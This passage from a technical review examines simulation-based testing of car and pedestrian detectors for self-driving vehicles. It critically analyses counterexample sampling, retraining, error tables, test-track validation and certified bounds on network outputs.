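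Dreossi and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 generated pictures. Its average precision and recall were both about 0.98 on 750 other random pictures from the same generator. They then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of the four sampling methods, added half of each set to the training pictures and kept the other half as a test set. A fifth test set mixed counterexamples from all four methods.

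The original detector's precision fell to 0.62 and its recall to 0.74 on the random counterexamples. On those from cross-entropy sampling, precision fell to 0.37 and recall to 0.49. A fall was inevitable because these sets contain only pictures the detector had already got wrong. These scores measure how serious the errors are, and the yields in the table below are a better guide to how common they are.

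For comparison, the group tried standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training pictures. The gains in the table are percentage points, averaged over the five test sets. The last two columns show how many counterexamples each method found in 10,000 tries and the average time to find one.

| Method | Precision gain | Recall gain | Found in 10,000 tries | Seconds per counterexample |
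|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 4.91 | 4.46 | – | – |
| Uniform random | 14.43 | 14.56 | 103 | 30 |
| Halton | 16.05 | 14.57 | 287 | 92 |
| Random with minimum distance | 14.95 | 14.26 | 96 | 55 |
| Cross-entropy | 16.11 | 6.18 | not reported | not reported |
| Guided by past errors | – | – | 329 | not reported |

Training on counterexamples clearly helped more than standard augmentation, although it had an advantage because the test sets came from the same searches as the counterexamples. The differences between the sampling methods are harder to judge because each result is the mean of five runs and the paper does not report how much the runs varied. Halton's lead of 1.6 points in precision over uniform sampling could therefore be due to chance.

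Halton's advantage in recall is only 0.01 points, and even that is doubtful. Averaging the recall figures that the paper lists for each test set gives Halton a gain of 13.3 points instead of the published 14.57. The same calculation reproduces the other methods' published averages to within rounding. Halton therefore seems to have done slightly worse than uniform sampling on recall.

Cross-entropy sampling had the largest gain in precision and by far the smallest gain in recall among the counterexample methods. Recall rose by 21 points on the method's own counterexamples but by less than 4 on each of the other test sets. This fits the method's focus on a few weak areas, which makes the new training pictures resemble one another and help little elsewhere.

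The yields and times are hard to reconcile. Uniform sampling took about 97 tries and 30 seconds per counterexample, or 0.3 seconds per try. Halton sampling took only 35 tries but 92 seconds, or 2.6 seconds per try. Calculating a Halton point takes almost no time, and drawing and testing the picture should take the same time with either method. The paper attributes the longer times to the extra iterations that diversity requires, but Halton's yield implies fewer iterations.

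Halton's yield is surprisingly high. If counterexamples fill 1% of the modification space, evenly spread points should land on them about 1% of the time, as random points do on average. Better coverage makes that share more predictable but should not nearly triple it. Uneven coverage in 14 dimensions might contribute to the increase, as might a difference between the runs.

Even the 1% yield from uniform sampling looks low given the detector's ordinary test score. Any picture with a missed car is a counterexample, so counterexamples must account for the whole 1.6-point shortfall in recall on the ordinary test set. Recall on random counterexamples falls short by 26 points on average, which implies that about 6% of random pictures are counterexamples. Because of these mismatches, the comparison supports retraining on counterexamples much better than it supports any ranking of the sampling methods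 by speed.

### VerifAI and later driving tests

The group later built several of these methods into VerifAI, a toolkit for testing whole systems in simulation. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) divide the toolkit's samplers into passive ones, which ignore earlier results, and active ones, which use them. Random and Halton sampling are passive and suit a tester who wants varied pictures, for example to use in training. Cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation, the family to which the 2017 active search belongs, are active and efficiently find counterexamples that are similar to one another.

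The 2019 paper also lists simulated annealing as passive, but the toolkit's documentation, VerifAI's *Search Techniques*, lists it as active. The documentation is probably right, because simulated annealing normally uses each trial's score to choose the next trial. Testers can describe their scenes in Scenic, a programming language for generating random scenes within set limits. When a Scenic program leaves a parameter for VerifAI to sample, VerifAI uses the Halton sampler by default, and testers can switch to cross-entropy with one line of code.

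Researchers still use both active methods in driving tests. For example, *D4+* (2025) combines VerifAI and Scenic to search for hostile driving manoeuvres, and examines Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy for the task.

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of model as the worked example, a Gaussian process with zero mean and a squared-exponential kernel. They tested a motion planner, the software that decides a car's path, while varying the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. A full grid took 1,331 simulations and revealed two groups of failures. In one group, the planner could not find any path at the start, and in the other, the car left the road. In runs where the active search found both groups, it needed fewer than 100 simulations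 on average.

The grid is a weak baseline, though. The two groups contain 52 and 56 of the 1,331 settings, so picking settings from the grid at random would hit both after about 37 simulations on average. The study doesn't include this random baseline. An active search helps more when failures are much rarer.

Awasthi and colleagues' comparison of search rules is more informative. They ran one greedy rule ten times with each of two failure measures. It missed one of the two groups of failures in five runs with one measure and in two runs with the other. The greedy rule tended to keep testing near the first failure it found. Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the Gaussian process and tests the point where that function predicts the worst result, found both groups every time.

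All these methods search within parameters that a person has already chosen. Parashar and Fan (2026) address that choice in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*. They used a language model to turn US crash reports involving automated vehicles into simulated scenarios, with details such as roadworks that a standard test of braking behind another car leaves out. To keep the set small and varied, they sorted the crashes into 20 clusters and generated one scenario for each. Bayesian optimisation or another numerical search can then adjust the speeds and distances within each scenario.

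## What the tests found and how to judge it

The case study in the 2017 paper used one countryside road and one car model, a Honda Civic. Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of the Civic at different places on that road and used them to analyse SqueezeDet and YOLO.

### Blind spots in two detectors

Their plots show each picture as a point in three dimensions. Two axes give the position of the car's centre, the height gives the IoU, and the colour gives the detector's confidence. A second kind of plot lays the same points over the road photograph, with marker size showing the IoU.

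A high point with high confidence is a good detection, while a low point with high confidence is a badly placed box that the rest of the vehicle would probably act on. A group of low points in blue, the colour for low confidence, marks a blind spot.

SqueezeDet had high confidence and IoU over most of the road but a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO's confidence and IoU fell as the car moved further away, and it had a blind spot at the far left.

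YOLO's decline with distance is less surprising, because distant cars have smaller bounding boxes. Distance doesn't explain why a detector would fail on only one side of the road. Even a region covering 2% of the positions receives about 20 of 1,000 evenly spread pictures, enough to show up as a cluster.

The paper contains no error counts, so readers cannot tell what share of the pictures either detector got wrong. The plots also show only the car's position. If the contrast varied too, as in the paper's three-parameter example, neighbouring points may come from pictures that look quite different.

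Dreossi and colleagues limited their findings to "this combination of background and car model" and wrote that a full comparison would need other cars and backgrounds. A second background would also help show whether the car's position or the scenery behind it caused the blind spots.

### Two classifiers on a desert road

In the group's earlier test on 1,000 lattice points, from the paper on emergency braking, the car was on a two-lane desert highway. Dreossi and colleagues tested two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs.

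AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss them in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggested that its training pictures might have included too few cars in that position. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, including the isolated error among correctly classified pictures. In the misclassified picture, the car was close to the camera and left of centre.

They then interpolated linearly between the tested points to map where each classifier was likely to fail. On 300 random pictures, the maps were wrong 26 times for AlexNet and 52 times for Inception-v3. Inception-v3 was the better classifier, but its map was wrong about one picture in six, perhaps because scattered errors are harder to interpolate than one large region of errors. Such a map is useful for choosing the next pictures to test, but it is a poor substitute for running the classifier.

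### Which errors cause a crash

The braking study then tested whether failing to detect a car leads to a collision. Its simulated vehicle uses radar to measure the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, it relies on a camera and an image classifier. The obstacle is a stationary car, and the vehicle's distance to it must never fall to zero.

Trying every picture at every speed would take far too long, so Dreossi and colleagues first simulated two imaginary classifiers:

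1. With a classifier that is always right, they recorded the combinations of speed and distance from which the vehicle avoids a collision.
2. With a classifier that is always wrong, they recorded them again.
3. They kept the combinations that were safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Only there can the classifier's answer decide whether the vehicle crashes.
4. They looked for misclassified pictures at the matching distances and simulated the vehicle with them.

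Each simulation produces a number called robustness. It is positive if the vehicle meets the requirement and negative if it does not, and its size shows by how much. For this requirement, robustness is the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run. A negative distance presumably means that the simulated car drove through the obstacle.

| Speed | Initial distance | Position of the car ahead | Robustness | Collision |
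|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.60 | Yes |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.86 | Yes |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Far right | 9.09 | No |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.38 | Yes |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Far left | 12.41 | No |

AlexNet was the classifier in these runs. Moving the lead car from the middle of the road to a place where the map predicted a correct answer prevented the collision at the same speed and distance. Failing to detect the car did no harm in other runs, such as the one at 25 mph and 45 metres, where the robustness was 7.67.

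The isolated Inception-v3 error was harmless for another reason. The car in that picture was 4.88 metres away, where the system uses radar and ignores the camera. A vehicle starting that close at 4 mph or more hits the obstacle even with a perfect classifier, so the error adds no collisions. In this study, the camera affects braking only between 30 and 60 metres. Judging by the distances in the paper, the picture generator covered about 200 metres, so only about 150 of the 1,000 lattice pictures fell in that range.

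The simple vehicle model may be partly responsible for the collisions. At 25 mph, a car braking hard on a dry road stops in about 9 metres, well within the radar's 30-metre range, and the paper doesn't explain why the radar fails to prevent the collisions. The results also fall into two groups, with every reported collision near −24 and every reported safe run between 7 and 13, which suggests that the model sometimes brakes far too late. With a better brake controller, the same failures to detect cars might not have led to collisions.

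Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) argued in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* that an attack that fools one network may have no effect on the whole vehicle, because the vehicle senses, plans and acts many times a second and its designers build in some tolerance for errors. They preferred to search for unsafe behaviour of the complete simulated vehicle from the start, instead of collecting still pictures that the network gets wrong and checking them afterwards. Their requirements can also include time limits. For example, the perception system must classify a road user correctly within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A test on still pictures cannot check this because it cannot distinguish a momentary miss from a lasting one.

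### Looking for patterns in the errors

A list of several hundred counterexamples is hard to read, so the 2018 follow-up introduced error tables. Each row describes one counterexample. The columns hold the generator's settings, such as brightness and car position, and descriptions a person has added, such as car colour or road type.

Dreossi and colleagues analysed the two kinds of column separately. For features without a natural order, such as car models and backgrounds, they counted which combinations occurred most often. In a table of 500 counterexamples, 13 combined a forest road with one white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

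Thirteen cases are 2.6% of the table, and the paper does not report how often the same combination occurred in pictures that SqueezeDet got right. If the generator draws many white cars and many forests, the combination will appear often among the errors for that reason alone. The count also doesn't show which of the cars the detector missed. A direct test would generate a few hundred pictures of this combination and compare their error rate with the average.

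For ordered features, such as brightness, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out and gives each feature a value for its share in that direction. In the same table, the value was 0.74 for the first car's sideways position, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast.

The paper interprets these values in two opposite ways. In its general explanation, the detector is sensitive to features with small values and little affected by those with large values. The discussion of the 500 counterexamples then treats large values as signs of sensitivity. In a later analysis, position again had the largest value (0.77), but this time the paper concludes that the detector is more sensitive to changes such as brightness than to the cars' positions.

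The general explanation is closer to what the method measures. Suppose a detector fails only in dark pictures, wherever the car is. The counterexamples will be spread across the whole road but have nearly the same brightness, so position gets a large value and brightness gets a value near zero, although darkness causes every error. Even this reading requires comparing the spread of the errors with the spread of all the tested pictures, because a feature that varies widely in the test will also vary widely among the errors.

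Error tables were still useful for retraining. The group narrowed the search to the car models and backgrounds that recurred most in a table, and added 250 of the resulting pictures to SqueezeDet's training set. On the random counterexamples, precision rose to 0.749 and recall to 0.866. Adding 750 randomly found counterexamples had given 0.763 and 0.867, so a third as many pictures brought almost the same improvement.

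### Retraining again and again

A detector retrained on one set of counterexamples might still fail on others, so the group repeated the cycle, using uniform random sampling. In each round they searched for counterexamples to the current detector, added some to the training pictures and kept half for testing. They trained four versions per round, with different numbers of added pictures, and continued with the best. The table shows precision and recall for the original detector and for the best version after each round.

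| Detector | Ordinary test pictures | Errors from round 1 | Errors from round 2 | Errors from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 / 0.984 | 0.70 / 0.80 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 0.988 / 0.991 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.84 | – |
| After round 2 | 0.990 / 0.994 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 0.70 |
| After round 3 | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.95 |

The search took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The group stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. If each round collected a similar number of pictures, errors were roughly four times rarer in the third than in the first. Dreossi and colleagues called the growing search time an informal measure of increasing assurance.

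Training on the counterexamples also improved the detector's results on ordinary pictures. After the third round, however, it did slightly worse than before on the errors from the first two rounds. Adding more counterexamples did not always help, either. In the third round, the version with the most added counterexamples had lower precision on all three sets of errors than the version in the table.

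The search time measures how hard it is to find pictures from this generator that SqueezeDet gets wrong. SqueezeDet had already trained on thousands of the generator's pictures, so it may have partly learned patterns specific to them. The fifty-hour search used no photographs, so it is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss a real car.

A separate experiment, in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, tested how retraining the network affects the whole vehicle. Dreossi and colleagues used Udacity's driving simulator, in which a car brakes when a small CNN recognises a cow on the road. The network classified about 95% of its test pictures correctly. The group varied the cow's sideways position, angle and colour until they found cases where the car hit the cow, then retrained the network on misclassified pictures.

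The retrained networks reached about 92% on the validation pictures, but the car still hit the cow. The collision was slower because the network recognised the cow earlier and the car braked sooner. The paper gives no speeds, so it is unclear how much milder the impact was.

The group also tried a training rule that ignores a wrong answer unless the network is clearly more confident in it than in the right one. With one setting, accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 11% to 89%, but accuracy on the original test pictures fell from 69% to 50%, which is about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers. The group called the result very preliminary.

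### From simulation to a test track

Members of the Berkeley group later checked whether simulated failures also happen to a real car. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. VerifAI varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

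About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests to repeat on the track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe. Setting up took eight people half a day, so it makes sense to use simulation to choose which tests to run.

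They made 23 runs. Of the eight runs of the unsafe tests, five were unsafe on the track (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the other 15 runs, 14 were safe (93.3%). If all the runs were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But repeated runs of two tests are not fully independent, and all seven tests come from one scenario.

Individual runs matched the simulation poorly. In one test, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. In another, it ranged from about 3 to 14 metres across track runs. When Fremont and colleagues fed settings measured on the track back into the simulator, the real and simulated paths differed at the worst moment by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to pick out promising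 tests but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

The collision began when the perception software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Only one of the six unsafe runs had this cause. Four came from bad planning, with the car alternating between giving way and going ahead, and one from a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. The car's perception software relied on lidar, so the study provides no direct evidence that blind spots found by testing a camera detector on pasted pictures also occur on a street.

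### Proofs that cover a range of scenes

The detector may fail at a setting between the ones tested, however many pictures a tester samples. In 2017 the group considered it practically impossible to prove that a CNN always detects an object, partly because nobody could state the requirement in terms of pixels. It is easier to state in terms of scene parameters, for example that the network gives the right answer for every camera position within a certain range. Researchers can now prove some statements of this kind.

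The method starts from a three-dimensional model of a scene. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used scenes made of up to 750,000 Gaussians, which are soft, coloured blobs that together look like a photograph. For a camera that may move 10 centimetres sideways, the program calculates the lowest and highest colour value that each pixel can take. Every picture from that range of positions lies between the picture made of the lowest values and the one made of the highest.

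Later that year, in a conference paper also called *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) passed the bounds through a neural network, layer by layer, to obtain a lowest and highest possible score for each class. If the score for "car" must lie between 2.1 and 3.0 and no other class can exceed 1.8, the network will output "car" for every camera position in the range, including untested ones. If another class could reach 2.3, the result would be inconclusive, and the user would have to divide the range into smaller pieces and try again.

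A result can be inconclusive even when the network makes no error, because the bounds treat each pixel largely on its own and so include pictures that no camera position would produce. Much of the work therefore goes into keeping the bounds narrow. In one small example, a standard way of bounding a matrix inverse gave a width of 1.22, while the new method gave 0.70, close to the 0.66 estimated by sampling. For whole pictures, Ji and colleagues reported an over-approximation error of up to 3% compared with sampling. They applied the method to scenes of up to a million Gaussians and to three kinds of network, including the detector YOLO.

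Another way to obtain a proof is to sample on a grid and limit how much the outputs can change between its points. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* does this for a 2026 camera-position estimator. Its guaranteed error combines the grid spacing with limits on how fast the networks' outputs can change. The guarantee applies to a known object in uncluttered surroundings. The 2017 test had evenly spread samples but no such limit for SqueezeDet or YOLO, so its 1,000 pictures could reveal blind spots but could not rule out others.

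Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, worked in the opposite direction, from a picture to the set of positions from which a camera could have taken it. They divide the possible positions into boxes, calculate which pixels the object could cover from each box, and discard the boxes that are inconsistent with the picture. The true position is certain to lie in one of the remaining boxes, even if a limited number of pixels are wrong. Their tests included real, noisy pictures. The method needs black-and-white images from a special camera that responds to changes in brightness. It also needs an object whose shape is well known, such as a stop sign or runway markings, though it allows for some uncertainty in that shape. A car detector, by contrast, has to recognise thousands of shapes, many partly hidden behind other vehicles.
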